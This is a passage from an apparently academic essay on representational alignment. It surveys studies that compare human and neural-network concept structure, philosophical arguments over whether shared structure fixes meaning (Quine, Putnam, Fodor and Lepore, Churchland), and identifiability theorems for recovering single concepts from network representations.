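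Human similarity judgements look quite different from a vision network's. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the human choices with 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, an image classifier. For each triplet of photographs, they paired the two whose vectors had the largest inner product and treated the third as the odd one out. The choices yielded 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, and the two similarity matrices correlated at 0.55. Raters who didn't know which system each dimension came from judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, and far more of the network's to be about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias towards appearance, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions as well as pictures.

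People give more weight to visual features than a language model does, and more weight to semantic features than an image classifier does. The findings are consistent because people's weighting falls between the two models'.

Some of the network's dimensions also only appear to match human ones. The best-matched pair of human and network dimensions correlated at 0.80, and when Mahner and colleagues examined single dimensions with the usual methods for interpreting networks, the labels seemed right. But a direct comparison with people showed that the network's "animal" dimension was high for some cages and wire mesh and very low for some animals. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so this may be a proxy, as redness is for ripeness. In many triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

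The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Du and colleagues found that similarities based on the answers of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, while those based on distances between vectors from its visual part had a correlation of 0.42. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 69 to 82% of the variance in human similarities, depending on which of three tasks the people had done. GPT-3's similarities changed across tasks, while people's stayed much the same. GPT-3 is an old model, but the finding is a reason not to infer the structure of a system's concepts from its answers to one task.

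The models' match to brain recordings depends heavily on the measure. Du and colleagues compared the human, GPT-3.5 and Gemini dimensions with scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Under RSA, GPT-3.5's dimensions scored about 60% as high as the human ones and Gemini's about 85%. A fitted encoding model, which is more flexible, hid most of this difference, with GPT-3.5 reaching 90% and Gemini nearly matching the human dimensions.

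### Colour, taste and movement

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) examined whether models trained only on text could learn anything about how things look. It compared the models' vectors for colour words with a colour space designed to reflect human perception. The relations between colours in the two spaces corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Text evidently contains some information about which colours look alike, presumably because people talk about similar colours in similar ways.

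*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to about 4,442 words and 18 kinds of rating. Seven of these, such as pleasantness and concreteness, do not concern any particular sense or movement. Six measure how far people experience a thing through a given sense, and five measure how far they experience it through movements of a given body part. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. The study compared them with ratings from GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text alone, and from GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images.

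Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the ratings for which they found no good evidence of a shortfall:

| Ratings | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a sense or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The decline from the first row to the last fits the idea that some parts of a concept come from bodily experience. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for ratings that correlate with vision in people, such as how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of that correlation explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

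GPT-4 is hard to fit into this explanation. For taste, its agreement with people was only 0.05 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5, and pictures contain no tastes. GPT-4 may have extracted more from text, in which case the gap reflects the limits of the weaker models rather than of language. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than their access to images, and their developer has released too little about their training to separate the causes. The instructions also matter, because the prompt for emotional arousal asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", which tests knowledge of people's ratings more directly than how a model organises the words internally.

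### Prototypes, convex regions and few examples

In these comparisons, a concept is a position or a direction. Theories of concept learning also make predictions about the shape of the region a concept occupies.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Prototype theory holds that a concept is a summary of its typical members, and that a thing belongs to the concept if it is similar enough to that summary. If networks have such concepts, matching each object to the nearest category average should sort objects correctly. Du and colleagues tested this on 1,112 objects in 18 categories. The method assigned 87.1% of objects to the correct category using the human dimensions, 83.4% using GPT-3.5's and 78.3% using Gemini's, compared with about 10%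 by chance.

The theory also predicts that distance from the prototype should match human ratings of typicality, which is a harder test. Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. Clusters of language-model vectors matched the broad human categories well above chance, but closeness to the category's name matched typicality only weakly. They also gave each grouping a cost:

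cost = information needed to specify an item's group + β × spread within groups,

where β sets how much spread matters. A few large groups are cheap to specify but have a wide spread. By this measure, the models' clusters were more efficient than the human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people give up compression in return for finer distinctions and flexibility. There is a simpler explanation for part of the difference, though. If one measures spread in a model's own vector space, clusters drawn from that space start with an advantage.

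The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. A region is convex if everything between two of its members also belongs to it. "Red" is plausibly convex, while "red or green" is not, because yellow lies between the two. Prototypes give convex regions automatically. For two prototypes p and q, the difference in squared distance from a point x is

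‖x − p‖² − ‖x − q‖² = 2x·(q − p) + ‖p‖² − ‖q‖².

The right side contains x only once, in an inner product, so the border between the two regions is a straight line or a flat plane. A region is convex if it consists of all the points that lie on a given side of each of its flat borders.

Tětková and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, found approximately convex regions in networks for images, text, audio and other data. In the last hidden layer of a softmax classifier, the region where one answer gets the highest score always has flat borders, so it is convex even if the network classifies badly. Convexity is informative in earlier layers, or for human categories that played no part in training. Invertible linear maps also preserve convexity, because they keep a point between two others between them. Two networks with equal predictions could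 therefore agree on which concepts are convex in their last hidden layers and still disagree about distances and nearest prototypes.

People can often learn a concept from a few examples. If a concept is a compact region around a prototype, the average of those examples is a good estimate of its centre. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples, so five may be enough if the region is small compared with the gaps between concepts. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, found that this averaging rule learns new visual categories accurately from the vectors of trained image networks. A network can therefore learn a new category quickly once it has a suitable space, but learning that space took a very large number of photographs.

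### Variation between people

All of these studies compare a network with a single human concept, which most of them construct by pooling many people's answers. The 4.7 million odd-one-out choices came from 12,340 people. On average, each person judged about 380 of more than a billion possible triplets, far too few to work out how any one of them organises the objects. Differences between people's answers count as noise in the noise ceiling, although those people may have different concepts.

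In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity and feature judgements about animals and politicians to estimate how many versions of each concept exist in the population. They found at least ten to thirty, even for common nouns. If ten versions were equally common, two people chosen at random would share one only 10% of the time, and with thirty versions, about 3%. These figures would be higher if some versions were more common than others. People were mostly unaware of the variation and overestimated how many others shared their own version.

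Averaging different people's versions of a concept may produce a concept that nobody has. Suppose that half of all shoppers judge ripeness entirely by colour and the other half entirely by softness. The pooled data would suggest a concept that weights both features equally, which no shopper has. A network that matched one shopper perfectly would seem only moderately similar to humans when compared with the pooled data.

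Pooling can also make a network match individual people's judgements better than other people do. Suppose each person's rating is a shared part plus an equally large personal part. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50, but the shared part alone correlates with each person's ratings at 0.71. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of how pleasant words are, where all four models agreed with individuals more closely than individuals agreed with each other. A model trained on many people's writing may have learned roughly what they have in common.

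"The human concept" of a tomato could therefore mean the population average, the part that most people's versions share, or one particular person's version. Pooled judgements mainly test the average. A researcher who wants a network to share a concept with its user needs the user's own version, and would have to collect far more than 380 answers from that user.

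## Philosophical arguments on whether shared structure fixes a concept

Suppose a researcher collected enough answers from one shopper and found a network that always agreed with the shopper about which tomatoes are alike. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the network and the shopper shared a concept. On one view, a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts, so a perfect match would mean that they did. On another, the same pattern of relations can stand for many different things, and something besides the pattern has to determine which one it stands for.

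### Four arguments that structure leaves meaning open

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language by watching its speakers. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing can't show which of these the word refers to. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one helps only if the linguist can already translate "the same as". A rival who takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit part" can translate that phrase as "part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers ever do. Work on natural latents includes a formal reply. In a neural network, a hidden unit that responds to pictures of rabbits could likewise represent rabbits, rabbit parts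 or rabbit stages, and finding a matching unit in a second network doesn't show which.

Nelson Goodman's 1955 example concerns prediction. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) restates it with the year 2050. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about an emerald first dug up in 2051. Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" contains an "or" by defining "bleen" as blue and observed before 2050, or green and not observed before then. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs an "or" to define "green", as grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before then. Each pair of words looks simple to people who start with it. A network trained today could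 have a state that has tracked green and grue equally well, and the same would be true of that state in a thousand other networks.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that, beyond our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related but not what the parts or the relations are in themselves. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it. In logic, a relation is a set of pairs, and we can choose the pairs freely. The three tomatoes in the earlier example lay 3, 4 and 5 units apart. We can give the same structure to any three things, such as a shoe, the Moon and last Tuesday, by assigning 3 to the first two, 4 to the last two and 5 to the remaining pair. The claim that some relation in the world has the same structure as a network's vectors therefore tells us only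 that the world contains enough things. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), applies this to reference. Take a language with three names and two predicates, and reinterpret it by moving every name along by one object:

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the tomato" | the tomato | the plum |
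| "the plum" | the plum | the bucket |
| "the bucket" | the bucket | the tomato |
| "is edible" | tomato, plum | plum, bucket |
| "is heavier than" | bucket–tomato, bucket–plum, tomato–plum | tomato–plum, tomato–bucket, plum–bucket |

On the permuted reading, "the tomato is edible" is about the plum, and it is true because the plum is on the permuted list of edible things. "The bucket is edible" is about the tomato, and it is false because the tomato is not on that list. "The tomato is heavier than the plum" is true because the permuted list for "heavier than" includes the pair plum–bucket. Every sentence keeps its truth value, including those built with "and", "not" or "all", so knowing which sentences are true isn't enough to identify the right reading. Three objects allow five such rereadings. Putnam extended the result to truth values in every possible circumstance, so adding sentences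 about what would happen if things were different doesn't help either.

The permutation argument is compatible with the methods that translate between networks without pairs. In the example used for those methods, the three unlabelled tomatoes were identifiable because the sides of their triangle had different lengths. The objects in the table can also be told apart by structure, since one is the heaviest, one the lightest and one in between. The permutation still works because it changes what "is heavier than" stands for as well as what the names stand for. Insisting that the phrase stands for weight blocks the permutation, but relies on something other than the pattern.

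*Meanings as Conceptual Structures* (Gärdenfors, 1995) presents Putnam's argument that what words refer to can be permuted without changing the truth value of any sentence. It then proposes conceptual spaces, whose dimensions stand for particular qualities. If the dimensions come with meanings, most permutations fail. A long dispute about neural networks concerned where those meanings could come from.

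### The dispute over state-space semantics

In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in the space of a brain's possible activation patterns, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland 2007) describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in such spaces, rather than as wordlike elements in a language of thought. He illustrates this with a space of faces in which each dimension measures a feature such as the width of the nose. The proposal, which became known as state-space semantics, accounts for several psychological findings, including that people recognise a word faster just after seeing one with a related meaning, and that they largely agree about which things are alike.

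Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against the proposal in 1992. They pointed out that two people's concepts can occupy the same position only if they lie in the same space, which requires the same dimensions. But dimensions have meanings, so to say that two people share a dimension is to say that it means the same thing for both of them, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore divide the problem into three questions.

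One problem is how to choose the dimensions. A theorist could locate the typical apple in a space of colours, or the typical red in a space of fruits, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer either. Another problem is what gives a dimension its meaning. If "dog" gets its content from its position along certain dimensions, it would be circular for those dimensions to get their content from concepts like "dog". Giving the dimensions positions in a further space starts a regress. If Churchland says that contact with red things gives the redness dimension its meaning, then contact with dogs could do the same for "dog", and the space would be unnecessary.

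The remaining question is how to compare spaces with different dimensions. Suppose two people agree about Nebraska, except that the first knows how far it is from Guadalajara and the second has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that the second person's space lacks. Fodor and Lepore say that similarity between such concepts is undefined. They see this as a geometrical version of the familiar problem of how people with different beliefs can share concepts.

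Laakso and Cottrell responded with an experiment in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and published a fuller version of their argument in 2000. They accepted that a representation's content depends on its relations to other representations, but denied that comparing two spaces requires matching their dimensions. By their criterion, two points in different spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. They scored the similarity of two spaces much as representational similarity analysis (RSA) does, but correlated the distances themselves instead of their ranks.

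Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using measurements of reflected light. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the same samples in four ways: as 12 decimals, as 96 binary digits, as bell-shaped bumps of activity across groups of five units, and as a three-digit serial number. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using slightly modified versions of only the decimal and serial encodings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

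| Distances compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Networks with the same encoding and different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Networks with decimal, binary and bump encodings | above 0.8 |
| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units and the same encoding | 0.93 on average |
| Hidden layer and its own input, decimal encoding | 0.23 on average |
| Decimal and serial networks, second experiment | about 0.3 |

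The low correlation with the input shows that the hidden layers weren't just copying it. But the agreement between "species" is less striking because some of the encodings already arranged the samples alike. The distances in the decimal and bump encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before training, and those in the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each. Only the serial numbers were almost unrelated to the others, and they gave the weakest agreement, a correlation of 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training.

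The experiment answers part of the 1992 argument by giving a well-defined comparison between networks with three and ten hidden units, even though their dimensions differ. But the method requires labelled points, meaning that the researcher knows which sample produced each activation pattern. The researcher therefore pairs points across networks by what caused them, before measuring any distance. The score also can't show what the categories mean. If the five outputs had stood for five prices of paint, the same training would have produced the same distances. More generally, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrate how using RSA to compare complex systems can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

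Churchland called the result a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property that the thinker attributes to things. Laakso and Cottrell had shown at most how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Showing that similar brain states have similar contents would take a further argument, and Fodor and Lepore think that no such argument would succeed. Suppose one person thinks of rocks only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Another agrees about all of this but also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet it is doubtful that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

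They also doubt that similarity of content would be much use. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma. Explanations of behaviour face the same difficulty. A landscape with a tiger may closely resemble one without, but much of the purpose of cognition is to respond differently to the two. Things are similar only in certain respects, and the theory must specify which respects matter.

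Fodor and Lepore are right that a match between activation patterns must be interpreted before we can infer anything about meaning from it. But their demand for identical contents would also exclude most pairs of people, if even common nouns have ten or more versions in the population. They offer no solution and say that nobody else has one.

Churchland later developed Domain-Portrayal Semantics. According to *Harper's Fishing Nets*, a review of his book *Plato's Camera*, he holds that the brain learns high-dimensional maps of objective domains of features. A concept would then get its content from the part of the domain that it maps. This connects the pattern to the world, but Newman's objection still applies. A map of colours has the same structure as some relation among any sufficiently large set of things, so its structure alone can't make it a map of colours.

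### Causes, functions, uses and natural properties

A theory of content has to explain why "is heavier than" stands for weight rather than for the permuted relation. One candidate is causal history, for which Putnam himself gave an influential argument in 1975. He imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone knew what either liquid was made of, a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on the other planet could have had the same internal structure. Yet each used "water" to refer to a different liquid, and the obvious explanation is that they had dealt with different liquids.

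The main objection to causal theories is what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren apply to machine learning. A mental state that dogs usually cause may also occur when someone sees a horse in poor light. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or horse in poor light", and applying it to the horse is not a mistake. Light reflected from a dog and the image on the retina also cause the state, and causation alone doesn't determine which of these causes the state represents. Fodor proposed that the state means "dog" if horses trigger it only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if horses didn't. Critics doubt that this dependence can be explained without assuming what the state means. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a further difficulty with concepts such as justice and electrons, which have no characteristic appearance to respond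 to.

(Putnam would also say that the word "causes" is as open to permutation as any other. David Lewis replied that the proposal is for causation itself to fix reference, whatever our sentences about it mean.)

A second candidate is function. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tied a state's content to what evolution or learning selected it to do. This allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function just as a heart can fail to pump. The usual objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He behaves exactly like the person but has no history, so on this theory he has no thoughts. Landau and Keren favour a reply by Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but thinks they would acquire it as he learned from success and failure.

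Unlike Swampman, trained networks have a history. The more serious problem for them is that this history may not settle which function a state has. Training in the greenhouse, for example, would have favoured the same state whether it indicated redness or ripeness. Philosophers have long had the same argument about whether the state that makes a frog snap indicates flies or small dark moving things. Most small dark moving things in a pond are flies, so natural selection would have favoured the state either way.

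The way a system uses a state may narrow the options for which concept the state represents. Shea emphasises the "consumers" of a state, the parts of the system that act on it. If a tomato robot's later layers use a state to predict softness and sweetness as well as colour, "ripe" describes that state better than "red" does. But if use fixes content, content depends on everything downstream, and without a rule about which uses count, a small difference elsewhere in the system changes the concept. In an example from Fodor and Lepore, a certain pattern of activity in a group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, belong to a larger brain, that pattern may have another function or none. Two networks could likewise match perfectly at one layer but differ in that layer's function, and similarity scores would not detect the difference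 because they compare only the layers themselves.

Lewis's own proposal, in two papers from the early 1980s, relied on natural properties. These mark real similarities between things, whereas properties such as grue group things arbitrarily. On his view, when several interpretations fit people's use of a word equally well, the correct one assigns it the most natural property. This addresses all four arguments, since weight is more natural than the permuted relation and green is more natural than grue. A similar idea underlies much of the work on convergence. *An Ontology of Representations* describes the core intuition of that work as the belief that nature has joints, or real divisions, and that any sufficiently capable intelligence must eventually find them because it needs to predict.

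It is unclear how anyone could know which properties are natural. Every prediction that uses "green" can be restated using "grue" and "bleen", so no observation favours one vocabulary over the other. Goodman's paired definitions show that logical simplicity doesn't either. Ramidi and Scharp add that many ordinary words might turn out to need grue-like definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental.

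Naturalness might also favour concepts that people don't have. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced systems will keep human-like concepts of things such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to identify them than by the features people use. It predicts the opposite for physics, because people keep replacing their theoretical concepts with more useful ones. The concept of a pawn is useful only to someone who already knows the game of chess. The concept "ripe" seems to fall somewhere between "dog" and "pawn".

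These candidates can also work together. *Neurosemantics* (2002), a dissertation, describes the brain's cortex as a machine that builds models with the same structure as parts of the environment. The machine's design and its history of interaction with the environment determine what each model represents. Once that history has established that a map is about colours, for example, the map's shape can determine which point stands for orange. This combination seems more promising than any of the candidates alone, although it still needs an account of which parts of the history determine what a model represents.

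### Readings of the Platonic hypothesis

Three recent papers apply these arguments to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics that Huh and colleagues use, but argues that the mathematics is purely relational and doesn't require an ideal object behind the data. Similarity matrices compare representations with one another, and the proposed endpoint of convergence is a table of how often things occur together in the data.

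The alternative in *Reality and Practice* comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, which connected a word's meaning with its use. His best-known example is the word "game". As *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) explains, board games, card games and athletic contests share no single feature, only overlapping ones such as rules, competition or skill. On the relational reading, categories are useful compressions held together by such resemblances, and vision and language match because human practice, under physical constraints, connects them. The shared geometry would then reflect that practice at a particular time and should change with it. For example, "wireless" was once associated with radio sets and is now associated with internet connections. This example doesn't favour either reading, because the world changed along with the word. Better evidence would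 be a word whose neighbours changed while the things it describes stayed the same.

Landau and Keren accept a modest reading of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. But Huh and colleagues also compare the hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is. Landau and Keren argue that this stronger claim needs a criterion of content, which similarity scores cannot provide. They recommend asking what activations contribute to particular tasks, and tracing how parts of a network use them, instead of measuring convergence in the abstract.

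They also cite the correction for network width as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but the connection is weaker than they suggest. Gröger and colleagues showed that two networks can appear similar by chance. Even with all chance agreement removed, a similarity score would not establish what the networks' states represent.

Ramidi and Scharp separate five theses that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

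| Thesis | Claim about the structure | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Representational Alignment | Vectors from different languages and kinds of data share it | none of the others |
| Convergent Alignment | The shared part is growing | Representational Alignment |
| Alignment Accuracy | It represents the world accurately | Representational Alignment |
| Increasing Accuracy | It is becoming more accurate | Alignment Accuracy |
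| Platonic Representation | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Alignment Accuracy |

They defend the first, reject the last and take no position on the others. Their best argument against the Platonic thesis is that representations of dragons agree even though there are no dragons to explain the agreement. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have nearly the same neighbours, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents. A defender could reply that stories about dragons are part of the world too, but the shared model would then be partly a model of what people say and draw.

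Ramidi and Scharp also use heat to argue that many descriptions that seem to be about the world depend partly on how we represent it. Room-temperature water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in warm water. "Tomorrow will be twice as hot" can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit, since 5 and 10 degrees Celsius are 41 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. This argument counts against the thesis in their table, but less strongly against the modest reading, because a statistical model of reality needn't describe its fundamental level.

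Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is causal. People who go hiking encounter mountains, trails and tents together, so these things occur together in both their writing and their photographs. The structures match because both come from human experience of the same world. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that co-occurrence patterns "caused in the right way" may be enough to give a language model's words meaning. This suggestion depends heavily on the phrase "in the right way", which has to exclude the horse in poor light. They also describe the matching structures as nearly identical in form, which is too strong for vision and language.

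### The empirical claim without the metaphysics

Newman's objection doesn't affect the measurements. Researchers choose the inputs and specify the relation to compare, such as the distance between vectors, so a match isn't guaranteed. Exact distances did not match between vision and language networks. But networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text group things alike, which is a substantial finding even without the claim about fundamental reality. Whether this agreement grows with capability is still a question for experiments.

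Shared structure can also carry content from one system to another. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argue that it couldn't understand instructions for building a coconut catapult because it has never encountered a coconut. Ramidi and Scharp answer that an octopus with a camera could look for a map between the structure of its pictures and that of the messages. If it found one, it could work out what some of the words refer to, and perhaps produce a picture of a coconut. Their answer depends on the camera, because its pictures are already causally connected to things in the world and the map extends that connection to the words.

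The step from shared structure to the structure of the world is much harder to justify. The agreement could come from the world, from people's ways of experiencing and describing it, or from the training methods. Ramidi and Scharp take the last possibility seriously because many methods for producing vectors use similar operations and objectives, much as a file compression program gives very different documents the same format. Data from automatic instruments would help separate the first two explanations, if people hadn't selected the data for what interests them. But most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences they chose to write.

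## Theorems on when a single concept can be recovered or translated

Even if a rotation matches the two tomato sorters' vectors exactly, it doesn't show which direction, if any, is the concept "ripe", because it gives every direction a counterpart, including directions that mix ripeness and size. To identify single concepts, theorists must also assume something about how the concepts vary or how they produce what the system observes.

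### Two sets of variables for the same tomatoes

One common assumption is that the hidden variables behind the data are statistically independent. Nonlinear independent component analysis tries to recover such variables when the observations are an unknown and possibly curved function of them. A crop with four equally common kinds of tomato shows why independence isn't enough:

| Tomato | Ripe | Large | Matched |
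|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe and large | yes | yes | yes |
| Ripe and small | yes | no | no |
| Unripe and large | no | yes | no |
| Unripe and small | no | no | yes |

A tomato is "matched" if it is both ripe and large, or neither. Any two of the properties "ripe", "large" and "matched" are independent, because each combination of the two makes up a quarter of the crop, and any two determine the third. A learner could therefore describe the crop perfectly with "large" and "matched", and have no variable for ripeness. "Matched" looks contrived only to a learner that starts with "ripe" and "large", just as "grue" does to someone who starts with "green".

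The same problem arises for continuous variables. If each tomato has a ripeness score and a size score, both independent and following a standard bell curve, rotating the scores by 45 degrees produces new scores that are also independent and bell-shaped, but each mixes ripeness with size. A tomato with scores of 1 and 0, for example, now has scores of 0.71 and 0.71. Independent continuous variables with other distributions have the same problem, because they can be stretched into bell curves, rotated and stretched back. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen established in 1999 that independence isn't enough to recover the original variables when the function that mixes them can be curved. Francesco Locatello and colleagues extended this point in 2019 to neural networks meant to put each factor of variation in its own coordinate. Without further assumptions, unlabelled data can't show that such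 a network has succeeded.

If independent variables are mixed linearly, they can be identified as long as at most one of them follows a bell curve. Pierre Comon proved this in 1994, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) recounts. Once the variables' scale is fixed, only their order and signs remain undetermined. Two bell-shaped variables with the same scale form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes can't be recovered. Two variables spread evenly between fixed limits form a square instead, and tilting it makes the coordinates dependent, because a point at the far left corner can have only one height.

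### What breaks the tie

Side information can help when the curve is unknown. Suppose that in a second greenhouse 90% of the tomatoes are ripe, 80% are large, and the two properties are still independent. Then 74% of the tomatoes are matched. If "large" and "matched" were independent, 59% of the crop would have both properties, but 72% does. "Ripe" and "matched" are also dependent there, so only "ripe" and "large" are independent in both greenhouses. For continuous variables, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, report that a standard strategy needs 2n + 1 different environments or classes to identify n variables, which would mean five greenhouses for ripeness and size.

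An intervention can also rule out some choices of basic variables, if we assume that it acts on only one of them. Ethylene gas ripens a picked tomato without changing its size. This changes both "ripe" and "matched", so those two can't be the basic variables. "Large" and "matched" still could be, because only "matched" changes. A treatment that enlarged tomatoes without ripening them would rule out that pair as well. But the researcher has to know that each treatment acts on a single concept, which is part of what the method was supposed to discover.

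Sparsity means that only a few of many possible concepts are active at once. If three concepts each have their own direction in a plane and only one is active at a time, all the data lie on three lines through the origin, and the concepts' directions can be read from those lines. If two concepts could be active together, the points would fill the plane instead of forming lines.

Squires and Ravikumar derive the general version from classical work on dictionary learning. The result assumes that each observation is a weighted sum of directions, one per concept, with no noise. It also assumes that at most s concepts are active at once, that every combination of s concepts sometimes occurs, with strengths that vary continuously, and that any 2s of the directions are linearly independent. Under these conditions, the concepts are identifiable up to their order and scale. If up to two concepts can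 be active at once, the space must have at least four dimensions.

Standard sparse autoencoders rely on the same idea but don't enforce the condition on sets of directions, so they lack this guarantee. That may help explain why they don't always find the same units. Even Squires and Ravikumar's guarantees assume that the researcher knows the exact distribution of the observations, which no finite sample provides.

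### A common form for the guarantees

Squires and Ravikumar treat concept extraction as a choice between explanations. An explanation has two parts, a distribution over concepts and a rule for how concepts produce observations. Their example of two explanations that fit equally well has numbers that suit a ripeness sensor that can only read red or green:

| | Faulty sensor | Perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|
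| Share of tomatoes that are ripe | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a ripe tomato reads red | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance that an unripe tomato reads red | 0 | 0 |
| Share of red readings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a tomato is ripe after a green reading | 1/2 | 0 |

The readings alone can't determine which explanation is right, because the same variation could come from measurement error or from real differences among tomatoes. Concept extractors based on the two explanations would give different outputs for every green reading.

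Their main theorem gives a test for when such ambiguity is harmless. It requires the assumptions about the concepts to be separate from the assumptions about how concepts produce observations. The permitted concept distributions must all cover the whole concept space and assign zero probability to the same sets. Every permitted way of producing observations must consist of a continuous one-to-one function followed by the same random process. That process must never turn two different distributions into the same one.

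The concepts are identifiable up to a group of harmless changes, such as reordering, if that group contains every one-to-one re-encoding of the concepts that passes two tests. The first is that the re-encoding keeps the concept distribution within the permitted set. The second is that a different permitted way of producing observations can compensate for it. In linear independent component analysis, for example, only linear maps pass the second test. Requiring independence and fixed variance narrows these to rotations and reflections, and excluding Gaussian distributions leaves only changes of order and sign.

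The theorem makes guarantees easier to prove, but researchers still have to supply the assumptions. Their choice of permitted sets partly determines which concepts are recovered.

### Contrasts between classes

Zheng and colleagues avoid assuming linearity by using data sorted into classes, such as kinds of animal. They assume that a smooth function with a smooth inverse turns concept values into an image. Some concepts, such as whether the animal has a shell, depend on the class, while others, such as lighting, don't. Within each class, the class-dependent concepts are assumed to be independent of one another and of the other concepts. The fitted model must reproduce the distribution of images within each class and use no more links between classes and concepts than the true model has. A technical condition excludes data with too little variety to reveal these links.

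For pairs of classes, they show that the concepts found in only one class can be separated from all the concepts of the other. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell". It doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because sharks have both and turtles have neither.

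The result for all classes needs what Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. For each class-dependent concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class has the concept, and the others in the group have all the remaining class-dependent concepts between them. Sharks, snapping turtles and green sea turtles satisfy this for three concepts:

| Animal | Predator | Shell | Lives in the sea |
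|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | no | yes |
| Snapping turtle | yes | yes | no |
| Green sea turtle | no | yes | yes |

Comparing the snapping turtle with the shark isolates "shell", because the shark has the other two concepts but no shell. For each of those two concepts, there is also an animal that lacks only that one.

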